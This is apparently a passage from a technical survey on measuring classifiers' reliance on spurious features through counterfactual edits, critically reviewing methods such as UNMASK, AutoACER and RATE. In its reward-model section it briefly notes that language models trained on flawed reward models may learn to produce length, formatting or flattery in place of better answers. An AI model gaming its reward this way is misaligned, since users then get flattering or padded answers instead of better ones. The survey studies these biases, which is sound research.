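*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) uses generated images to repair classifiers. It calls an edit a false counterfactual if the edit changes the classifier's answer but not the correct one. A teacher labels 1,000 generated images, and the classifier then trains on them. With 100 examples of the rarer class and 1,000 of the other, this raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on a smile-detection task from 77.6% to 89.6%. It brought no gain in one of the easier settings, on microscope images of tissue. The teacher in these experiments was a model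 trained on better data, so some of the improvement may come from its extra knowledge. F1 can't distinguish this effect from reduced reliance, and the results include no ranking by reliance to compare with the F1 scores.

### Where the background goes inside a network

Edited pairs can also show where in a network the background has its effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a network on a photograph and on a copy with the background removed or replaced. At some layer $l$, they take the features from the first run and overwrite those at background positions with features from the second. They then let the network finish and calculate

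$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')},$$

where $z_c$ is the score for the class that the network originally predicted, $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the edited copy and $z_c^{(l)}$ is the score after the swap. A value of 1 means that the swap undoes the background's whole effect, and 0 means that it undoes none.

In early layers, the swap has nearly the same effect as editing the photograph. In later layers, information about the background has spread to the bird's positions, where the swap doesn't reach it. Wang and Lu call the point where $W_l$ drops and stays low "evidence lock-in". They found it in 86% to 93% of the pairs they examined, typically around 60% of the way through the network. They kept only pairs in which removing the attribute clearly lowered the score, so these pairs aren't a random sample.

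The paper's experiment shows that when a network processes a photograph of a lake and someone erases the lake partway through the computation, traces of it survive elsewhere in the network. It does not show that the network still responds to a lake after someone has edited it out of the photograph, as the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, could suggest.

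The paper also compares mitigation methods by accuracy and by cue residual, the distance between a method's predicted probabilities and the prediction without the background, as a share of the original distance. The methods include Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues designed for several known shortcuts, and Wang and Lu's own Evidence Reset, which replaces the background features at a layer chosen for each image.

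| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.8% | 75.8% | 0.89 | 94.7% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 95.0% | 91.0% | 0.64 | 92.8% | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 95.5% | 88.2% | 0.68 | 93.5% | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| DFR | 96.1% | 89.8% | 0.61 | 94.1% | 66.2% | 0.68 |
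| Last Layer Ensemble | – | – | – | 94.2% | 72.1% | 0.60 |
| Removing the attribute from the image | 94.1% | 85.7% | 0.36 | 91.9% | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 0.14 | 94.6% | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Average accuracy is a poor guide to reliance, since ERM has the highest average and the highest residual on both datasets. Worst-group accuracy agrees with the residual much better, except when the attribute is removed from the image. Removing it gives a far lower residual than Group DRO, Just Train Twice or DFR, but also lower worst-group accuracy, probably because the edited images look unfamiliar to a network trained on complete photographs. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 15 points, but most of the residual remained.

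By the published definition, the residual should be exactly 1 for an unmodified network (ERM) and 0 for a network given the reference's edited image (direct removal), but the reported values are about 0.9 and 0.4. Wang and Lu may have used a common reference network, or edited images differently for the method and the reference, so small differences between methods are weak evidence of a difference in reliance. Evidence Reset also has help that Group DRO and DFR lack. It needs a mask marking the background or object in every test image, and its training penalises the distance from the prediction without the attribute, which is almost exactly what the residual measures.

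## Measuring reliance by rewriting text

Text is easier to edit than a photograph when the attribute is a single word. A program can replace "Mexican" with "Indian" without needing a mask or leaving rough edges. Attributes such as an author's dialect or tone run through a whole text, so changing them means rewriting most of it, which a person or a language model can do.

### Where text pairs come from

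Word substitution is the method that takes the least work. For a dataset of online comments, Kumar and colleagues deleted every word on a fixed list. The list for religion includes "muslim", "church" and "hijab". A program can make thousands of these edits identically, but it can't check how they affect the meaning. The list for race includes "supremacists" and "trump", and a comment about white supremacists makes little sense with "supremacists" deleted.

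People can make more careful changes. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts make small changes to test examples, usually ones that change the correct label. An editor might turn "a film full of surprises" into "a film free of surprises", which reverses the sentiment by changing one word. Contrast sets of this kind test the core feature, so if a model's prediction stays the same, it is wrong on at least one of the two versions. They complement the flip rate because they expose models like Classifier E, which gives every input the same label. It has a perfect flip rate on spurious edits but labels only half of the examples in these pairs correctly.

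CEBaB (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise). A worker might change "great pasta and friendly waiters" to "great pasta but rude waiters". Bad service justifies a lower rating, so a good classifier should lower its prediction by the right amount. Other people rated the reviews, so an analyst can compare the change in the classifier's rating with the change in the readers' ratings. The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate the attribute's effect on the label from correlated data, as AutoACER (Kumar and colleagues) does.

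Language models can rewrite whole texts at low cost. Kumar and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model to change the signs of the author's race in tweets, and it turned "we don't wanna neva end" into "We don't want it to ever end." It also made unrequested changes, such as adding an exclamation mark and the hashtag "#CrackerBarrelCravings" to a flat remark about eating at a restaurant chain. Such changes matter when the task is to judge sentiment.

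### Group accuracy and reliance in the same classifiers

The AutoACER experiments are especially useful because they report both group accuracy and $\Delta\text{Prob}$, the mean change in predicted probability when the spurious attribute changes. They use four kinds of data.

| Data | Task | Spurious attribute | How the attribute is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Predict a label that depends partly on fruit or flower words | Film-genre words | Generate a sentence with the other genre |
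| Handwritten 3s and 4s | Predict a label set by the digit and its colour together | Rotation by 90 degrees | Generate the image with the other rotation |
| Tweets | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race, inferred from dialect | Rewrite with GPT-3.5 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic or not | Race, gender or religion mentioned | Delete listed words |

The correlation strength $\kappa$ is the share of examples in which two binary variables match. It ranges from 0.5, which means no correlation, to 0.99. For tweets and comments, the two variables are the label and the attribute. Kumar and colleagues raised $\kappa$ in these datasets by removing mismatched examples, so the training set at 0.99 is about half as large as at 0.5. For this reason, they warn against comparing results across values of $\kappa$.

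They compared AutoACER with ERM, Just Train Twice, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and a method they call Mouli+CAD. IRM uses several training sets with different correlations to find a classifier that works well on all of them. Mouli+CAD, described earlier, detects spurious attributes with a test by Mouli and Ribeiro, then adds edited copies of the training examples.

AutoACER's penalty uses an estimate of each attribute's effect on the label and targets the same changes that $\Delta\text{Prob}$ measures, so a low $\Delta\text{Prob}$ is expected. Mouli+CAD also trains on edited pairs, but it only rewards the correct label on each version and doesn't penalise differences in probability between the two versions.

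### Synthetic text

In the synthetic data, a sentence consists of three fruit or flower words followed by three film-genre words. In the harder version, a hidden factor also influences the label but contributes no words to the sentence. The genre is the only clue to the hidden factor and matches it with probability $\kappa$. The table gives the probability that the label is 1.

| | Hidden factor is 0 | Hidden factor is 1 |
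|---|---|---|
| Fruit words | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Flower words | 0.30 | 0.99 |

These probabilities determine how well two simple rules would do when $\kappa$ is 0.99. One rule predicts the label from the genre, and the other predicts it from the fruit or flower words. The majority consists of sentences whose genre matches the label.

| Rule | Overall accuracy | Majority | Minority | Mean of majority and minority |
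|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 84% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Fruit or flower | 64.5% | 59% | 95% | 77% |

The genre rule scores 19 points higher than the fruit-or-flower rule on overall accuracy but 27 points lower on average group accuracy, which here means the average of majority and minority accuracy. The fruit-or-flower rule has a gap of 36 points between its majority and minority accuracy, even though changing the genre never changes its answer. The gap comes from the hidden factor, which usually agrees with the genre and often outweighs the fruit or flower words.

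AutoACER had the best average group accuracy at every value of $\kappa$ and a very low $\Delta\text{Prob}$. These results are consistent with each other, because a classifier that ignores the genre gains far more accuracy on the minority than it loses on the majority. IRM also had a low $\Delta\text{Prob}$, but its average group accuracy was worse, so it probably lost useful information along with the genre.

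AutoACER achieved this with badly wrong estimates. When $\kappa$ was 0.8, its main estimator put the genre's effect on the label at 0.42, although the true effect is zero, and correctly put the effect of the fruit or flower words at 0.29. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simple linear classifier, that AutoACER prefers the right classifier if it ranks the effects correctly by a large enough margin. Here it ranked them in the wrong order and still worked, so the theorem can't explain the result. The apparent error in the printed penalty is a more plausible explanation, because it would make the estimates irrelevant.

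### Digit images

On the digit images, every method except Just Train Twice matched AutoACER's average group accuracy, but none had a $\Delta\text{Prob}$ as low. Mouli+CAD detected no spurious attribute in these data, so it applied no correction for the reliance on rotation.

In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues report that the other methods were more accurate than AutoACER on the majority group at high $\kappa$, while AutoACER was more accurate on the minority group. These differences largely cancel in the average. AutoACER's worst-group accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods, so worst-group accuracy gave at least some indication of them.

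In this dataset, the digit and its colour together completely determine the label, so a network can learn the task well while rotation still affects its confidence.

### Tweets

The measures conflict most on the tweets, where Mouli+CAD had the best average group accuracy but relied on race more than ERM did. In the appendix results, Mouli+CAD also beat AutoACER on minority accuracy and worst-group accuracy, while AutoACER had about the same accuracy as ERM on every group. Someone choosing among these methods by worst-group accuracy would therefore have picked a classifier more sensitive to race than one from ordinary training.

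The main experiment used settings chosen by overall validation accuracy. The appendix used settings chosen by a score that also rewards low $\Delta\text{Prob}$, and Mouli+CAD's $\Delta\text{Prob}$ was still high. Ignoring reliance when choosing settings therefore does not fully explain this conflict.

Kumar and colleagues leave open why Mouli+CAD's accuracy rose, but the rewrites may have helped mainly as extra training data. The gain disappeared when they halved the original dataset before adding the rewrites, leaving Mouli+CAD with as many different texts to learn from as the other methods.

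Adding AutoACER's penalty to Mouli+CAD left the gain in accuracy about the same and lowered $\Delta\text{Prob}$ below ERM's, so the higher accuracy evidently didn't require greater reliance on race.

Some of Mouli+CAD's high $\Delta\text{Prob}$ may not reflect reliance on race. A better sentiment classifier should react more strongly when a rewrite adds enthusiasm, as the restaurant hashtag does, and a more confident classifier would also show larger changes in probability. Both possibilities make the size of the increase in reliance uncertain, but worst-group accuracy is still not a good measure of reliance here. "Race" is also a loose description of the attribute, since a program assigned it from dialect and the rewrites mostly change spelling and grammar.

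### Civil Comments

The effects on Civil Comments were smaller. $\Delta\text{Prob}$ was at most 0.10 for every method, and AutoACER reduced it to nearly zero. AutoACER's group accuracies were also better than ERM's and comparable to Mouli+CAD's, so this time there was no conflict between accuracy and reliance.

But the race groups distinguish comments labelled "black" from comments labelled "white", whereas deletion compares a comment that mentions race with one that doesn't. A classifier that treats any mention of race as a sign of toxicity could have a large $\Delta\text{Prob}$ under deletion but none when "black" is replaced with "white".

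### Finding the attributes automatically

All these experiments start with a list of attributes to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a three-stage procedure that produces this list automatically for text classifiers, then uses rewriting to check what a classifier relies on. The main task is MultiNLI, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

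**Proposing features.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it, for example by testing whether the hypothesis includes "never" or "not". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. On MultiNLI this produced 625 candidates, and removing near-duplicates and patterns with faulty code left 172. UNMASK then keeps the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part, and selects the ten that score highest for strength, frequency and precision.

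**Screening on real data.** A pattern can often occur with a label without affecting the classifier. UNMASK therefore checks examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. The pattern passes if the classifier still predicts that label more often than it does on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. This stage compares different texts, so, like group accuracy, it can't separate the pattern's effect from that of anything else that tends to occur with it.

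To confirm that a classifier relies on a pattern, UNMASK uses GPT-4o to rewrite examples so that the pattern is removed but the correct label stays the same. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without access to the intended label. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. UNMASK counts a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant ($p < 0.01$).

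### What the edits confirmed

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten features on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and it confirmed the same features in each of three training runs. The table shows half of the ten features. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean change, BERT (points) | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
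|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

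The last pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee reliance. The general point is sound, as SPIRE's experiments on photographs also showed, but this example is weak evidence for it. The average change was about as large as for the confirmed negation pattern, and slightly larger relative to its variation (0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.28), but there were only 27 pairs. With the same average and variation, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had low power.

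RoBERTa's results are better evidence. On three features that UNMASK confirmed on BERT, BERT's probabilities fell by 7 to 10 points, while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points on average. Both models received the same pairs, so flaws in the rewrites can't easily explain BERT's drops.

Flaws in the rewrites could explain more of the other effects. A human reviewer examined 50 accepted edits for MultiNLI and judged that five did not fully preserve the correct label. If all five had changed the correct label, a perfect classifier would have shown an average fall of about 10 points without relying on any shortcut. The five were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely", so the true bias is probably smaller, but the measured effects on BERT were only 7 to 15 points.

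The results for word overlap are the most doubtful. HANS, a separate test set, contains pairs in which overlap is misleading, like "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". On its non-entailed pairs of this kind, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. Yet the UNMASK edits that removed overlap affected both models to a similar degree. A paraphrase with few shared words may make entailment harder for any model to recognise, in which case part of the effect reflects difficulty and not reliance on overlap.

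One edit can also count as evidence for several features. In an example about temples in Nepal, a single rewrite removed four patterns, including the general negation pattern and the contrast between "all" and "no one". Ravuru and Srivastava note that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each feature contributes.

### Use of a feature and whether it is spurious

On Civil Comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten features on both models. Six of these features contain words for race, religion or sexual orientation. Removing the patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points, with the largest fall for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid".

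An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this feature would be spurious only on an unusual definition of the task. The edits show that the classifier uses insults, but the analyst still has to judge whether it should. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words such as "terrible" and "excellent" on film reviews and confirmed none of them, with average changes below 1 point. They argue that these words are part of what a sentiment classifier is meant to measure. But insults are also part of what a toxicity classifier is meant to measure, and editing them had the largest effect. The method seems to identify features that the classifier can't easily replace with other evidence in the text, whether or not those features are spurious.

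The size of the changes also depends heavily on the edit. UNMASK reports a fall of 48.5 points on BERT for racial or ethnic identifiers. Kumar and colleagues also used BERT on Civil Comments, but found a $\Delta\text{Prob}$ of at most 0.10, or 10 points, when they deleted words related to race. UNMASK removes all the detected patterns in a comment together, so a rewrite that removes a racial term may also remove an insult. It also tests only comments that contain the pattern, and probably only toxic ones, whose probability can fall much further. The training data differed too. Either figure needs a description of the edits behind it before it can be reported as BERT's reliance on race.

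### Using the features as groups

The same lines of code can divide training examples into groups without human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. On Civil Comments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups worked about as well. However, these results come from different papers, and BERT's result varied by about 2 points between runs.

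Confirming the features by edits contributed little to this gain. BERT reached 70.7% with all ten features and 71.8% without the one that failed a stricter test, in which the edit removed only the target pattern. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Better candidate features mattered more. Using single words instead, chosen for their correlation with the label and put through the same statistical filter, gave 68.2%.

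UNMASK also directly compares reduced reliance with worst-group accuracy. Product of experts, one of the methods in the table, trains the main model alongside a simple model that can use only the surface patterns. Learning those patterns then does less to reduce the main model's training loss.

| Method, on BERT | Reduction in measured reliance | Worst group, MultiNLI | Worst group, Civil Comments |
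|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR, last layer only | 62.3% | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| DFR, whole network | 61.9% | 68.6% | 67.0% |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |

Ravuru and Srivastava don't say which task the reliance column refers to. If it refers to Civil Comments, the three methods rank in the same order on reliance and worst-group accuracy. If it refers to MultiNLI, the order is reversed, and retraining the last layer would have removed more than half of the measured reliance while lowering worst-group accuracy by 24 points. That could happen if the new layer responded less to everything, including the meaning of the sentences. The order on reliance is itself uncertain, because the two DFR versions are nearly tied and the reduction for product of experts varied by about 23 points between runs.

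### Reward models and post-training

Reward models may also rely on spurious features. If a reward model's score rises with length, formatting or flattery, the language model trained on it may learn to produce these instead of better answers.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first part of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a reward-model benchmark that contains preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. They found many surface patterns that predict which answer is preferred.

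| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Usual status | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

In the Focus part, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were rejected. The odds ratio implies that about 42% of shorter answers were rejected, so a simple rule about length would help pick the preferred answer.

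These results show correlations in the benchmark, but they are not evidence about any reward model, because the test did not include one. In Focus, long answers tend to be the rejected ones, so a reward model that favoured long answers, which is the usual concern, would do badly there, while one that simply favoured short answers would do well. Some of the patterns may also not be spurious. For example, when a prompt asks for someone's personal information, a refusal is often the right answer, and an apology is a normal way to begin one.

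To measure reliance, someone would have to rewrite an answer, for example by making it longer without adding content, and compare the reward model's two scores. Many reward models treat a difference in scores as log-odds of preference:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. The change in score is then the log-odds gap for that pair. If padding an answer raises its score by 0.8, the model gives the padded version a 69% chance of being preferred to the original.

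*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) sets the degree of spurious correlation in the training data to 10% or 90% instead of rewriting the test inputs. It uses synthetic versions of three kinds of task: mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents. It compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with DPO and KTO, which train on preferences.

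Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level of correlation. The preference-based methods could be relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context. Like worst-group accuracy, these results are only indirect evidence of reliance.

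## Where counterfactual measures go wrong

The definitions of reliance assume that the two versions of an input differ only in the spurious attribute, but real edits rarely achieve this. Even with perfect edits, people can disagree about whether the classifier should have changed its answer. A low flip rate for one attribute also does not show what else the classifier uses.

### Edits that change more than the attribute

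When someone asks a language model to make a blunt answer polite, the model may also correct the typos. If a reward model then gives the new version a higher score, part of the rise is due to spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a way to separate the two. Let $r(x)$ be the score of text $x$, let $x(1)$ and $x(0)$ be the perfect versions with and without the attribute, and let $\mathrm{Re}(x, w)$ be an actual rewrite that sets the attribute to $w$. The edit's own effect is

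$$\epsilon_w = r(\mathrm{Re}(x,w)) - r(x(w)).$$

For a text that starts without the attribute, the measured change is then

$$r(\mathrm{Re}(x,1)) - r(x) = \underbrace{r(x(1)) - r(x(0))}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_1}_{\text{effect of the edit}}.$$

Nobody can observe $\epsilon_1$ directly, because that would require the perfect version that the rewrite stands in for. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. Here is an invented example with a blunt answer that contains typos:

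| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Blunt | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Polite | No | 1.6 |
| Second rewrite | Blunt | No | 1.2 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives a naive estimate of 0.6 for the effect of politeness. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives 0.4, so the other 0.2 came from the difference in spelling.

The errors cancel on average under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so the language model can't be more likely to fix typos when it makes a text polite than when it makes one blunt. Second, their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect, so the reward model can't penalise typos more heavily in polite answers. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased under these assumptions, but they present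 the proof only as evidence that the approach can work.

They tested the double-rewrite estimate in a case where the true effect should be close to zero. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of an opening vowel on a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. As the share of misspelt words grew, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The test was favourable to the method because GPT-4o fixes typos nearly every time, which satisfies the first assumption.

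Length is harder to isolate. In one of their samples, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length on this answer falls from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. But the shortened version still explains an advantage that the original only names, so the second rewrite may not have fully undone the first, in which case 0.010 is too low.

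In real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length by double rewriting than by comparing different answers. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing different answers. One model designed to reduce this bias had improved less than it had appeared to under that comparison.

### Control edits for flip rates

Double rewriting corrects signed averages. In the invented example, a polite answer with typos would score 1.4 and its blunt, corrected rewrite 1.2, so a single rewrite would give politeness an effect of 0.2. The average of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, the correct effect. With equal numbers of polite and blunt answers, a single rewrite is therefore biased on average only if the edits' side effects differ between the two groups. Side effects don't cancel in this way in flip rates and absolute changes, which count them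 as changes whatever their direction. Double rewriting also can't detect behaviour like classifier D's, whose signed average is zero.

Interpreting a flip rate requires a baseline from a control edit, which changes the text but not the attribute being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. So most of the flips after the gender swap probably came from a general sensitivity to wording.

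The control has to change about as much text as the edit under test. In an experiment on medical triage, a small model's flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. Yang, Levy and colleagues used controls matched for length to re-examine a benchmark whose makers had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those concerned gender.

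Those tests used 100 patient descriptions. If both flip rates are around 10% and the flips are independent, the difference between the rates would have to be about 11 points to pass the researchers' strict threshold. They also acknowledge that paraphrasing a clinical text may change its meaning, which would make the baseline too high. A null result therefore means they couldn't distinguish the gender swap from a paraphrase, and gender may still have some effect.

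In a larger set of short biographies, changing a biography from male to female did lower a model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. The flip rate was only 0.7 points above the paraphrase baseline, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 and a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the prediction.

Image generators allow a control similar to the Mixed-Same images that Xiao and colleagues used to account for the effects of cutting and pasting. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) includes a "null intervention", which runs an image through the generator without changing any attribute, so any difference comes from the generator itself.

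Such a control misses side effects that occur only when the attribute changes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE, an earlier method, put dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces look older. This happened because age and beards were correlated among the men in the data. A null intervention would not produce the patches, and double rewriting would not cancel them if making the face young again removed them.

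### Checking the edits themselves

Researchers can also discard bad pairs before measuring reliance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model rated whether each pair of edited inputs isolated the intended concept, and 235 of 556 concepts (42%) failed the check. These edits were designed to isolate the concept, so studies without such a check may also contain many bad pairs. However, filtering limits the evaluation to concepts that are easy to edit.

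A change in the predicted label does not show that an edit is valid. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes an edit meant to make one aspect of a product negative that instead produced the phrase "poor and smooth", which is both negative and positive. People also sometimes disagree about edits. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators assessed 92 edits to scientific papers and disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of those to findings, partly because inserting a word like "significant" can be read as a statistical claim or as ordinary emphasis.

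Another option is to keep imperfect texts and adjust the estimate. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that naive estimates from generated text can be badly biased because the text mixes the intended change with other information. The paper reduces this bias by correcting statistically for the other information.

### Sensitivity that a good classifier should have

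A low flip rate is desirable only if the attribute should never affect the answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many features researchers call spurious should sometimes affect it. A director's name in a film review should not, because replacing "Spielberg" leaves the sentiment unchanged. But negation can change the correct answer. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction.

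They separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities. For a feature $x_i$ and a label $y$, averaged over the rest of the text, these are

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big), \qquad \text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. Both are low for the director's name. Negation has a high PN but a low PS, since many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. A good classifier has to use negation, and goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears.

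To test for that mistake, an analyst has to keep the feature and change the rest of the text until the correct label changes. The result then depends on what else changed. Joshi, Pan and He tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first but shares most of its words. The model got 56.2% of such pairs right in HANS and 93.6% in MultiNLI's development data. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so the model's low score on HANS partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

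Training for invariance can also do harm when the feature is necessary. Deleting information about word overlap from a model's features sharply lowered its accuracy on the minority group, but deleting information about an irrelevant punctuation mark did not.

Correlations in the data can't show which kind of feature one has. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with a toy model of restaurant reviews, in which the sentiment depends on two words together:

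| | "great" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | Positive | Negative |
| "wasn't" | Negative | Positive |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither word alone correlates with the sentiment, but changing either one always reverses it. Conversely, if most pizza reviews are positive and most sushi reviews are negative, the dish predicts the sentiment, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" wouldn't change it. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the task.

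The best defense of counterfactual measures is to compare the change in the prediction with the change in the correct answer, as CEBaB makes possible for restaurant reviews. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) accordingly pairs invariance tests with sensitivity tests, which use a small edit to reverse the correct label, as contrast sets do. However, someone has to label the edited texts, whereas a flip rate needs no labels.

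### Using unstable features safely

Some features are not part of what the classifier should recognise but still carry useful evidence. Eastwood and colleagues, in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), call a feature stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable if the relation varies. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses unlabelled data from a new environment to work out what an unstable feature indicates there.

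A classifier that uses only stable features first labels the new data, with some mistakes. A second classifier learns to predict those labels $\hat{Y}$ from the unstable features $X_U$. The method then corrects for the mistakes:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid X_U) + \alpha_0 - 1}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1},$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the first classifier's accuracies on the two classes. The correction requires the stable features to carry some information about the label, and the two kinds of feature to be independent within each class.

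Suppose classifier B, which classifies 85% of birds correctly, is applied to photographs from a site where waterbirds and landbirds are equally common but only 10% of backgrounds match the bird. B labels 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22%, of the images with water backgrounds as waterbirds. The formula gives (0.22 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.10, the true share of waterbirds among those images. B's imperfect labels are therefore enough to show that a water background now indicates a landbird. Finally, the method adds the log-odds from the bird and the background, adjusting for how common each class is.

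Eastwood and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the unstable feature matched the label in 95% and 70% of cases in two training sets but only 10% in the test set. ERM reached 9.9% accuracy. Their classifier reached 74.7% with stable features alone and 89.2% after adapting, close to the maximum of 90%. The gains on real images were smaller. Adapting added 2 to 3 points on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and all the methods performed about equally well on a medical dataset after proper tuning.

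In the synthetic test, the best classifier and a very inaccurate one can have the same flip rate. The best classifier always follows the unstable feature in its new direction, because that feature gives odds of 9 to 1 and the stable one only 3 to 1, so its flip rate is 100%. A classifier that follows the unstable feature in the old direction also has a flip rate of 100%, but its accuracy is 10%. The signed change would distinguish them, though only someone who knew the new correlation could tell which sign was better.

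Suppose reeds completely cover the bird in 10% of the images in every group of the invented test set. Two classifiers recognise every visible bird. When the bird is hidden, one guesses at random and the other uses the background.

| When the bird is hidden | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, ignoring the background | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Use the background | 99.5% | 90% | 10% |

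Using the background is clearly better for an archive with a known mix of groups. It is worse for users who take "waterbird" to mean that the bird itself looked like one, although for them the classifier should decline to answer instead of guessing. Separate flip rates for visible and hidden birds would show that the second classifier uses the background only when the bird is hidden, which an overall flip rate of 10% doesn't reveal.

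### Attributes that nobody has named

Counterfactual measures can test reliance only on attributes that someone has thought to edit. A low flip rate for backgrounds doesn't show whether a model relies on watermarks. On UrbanCars, reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another, and a researcher who edited only the first shortcut would have missed the increase and reported a success.

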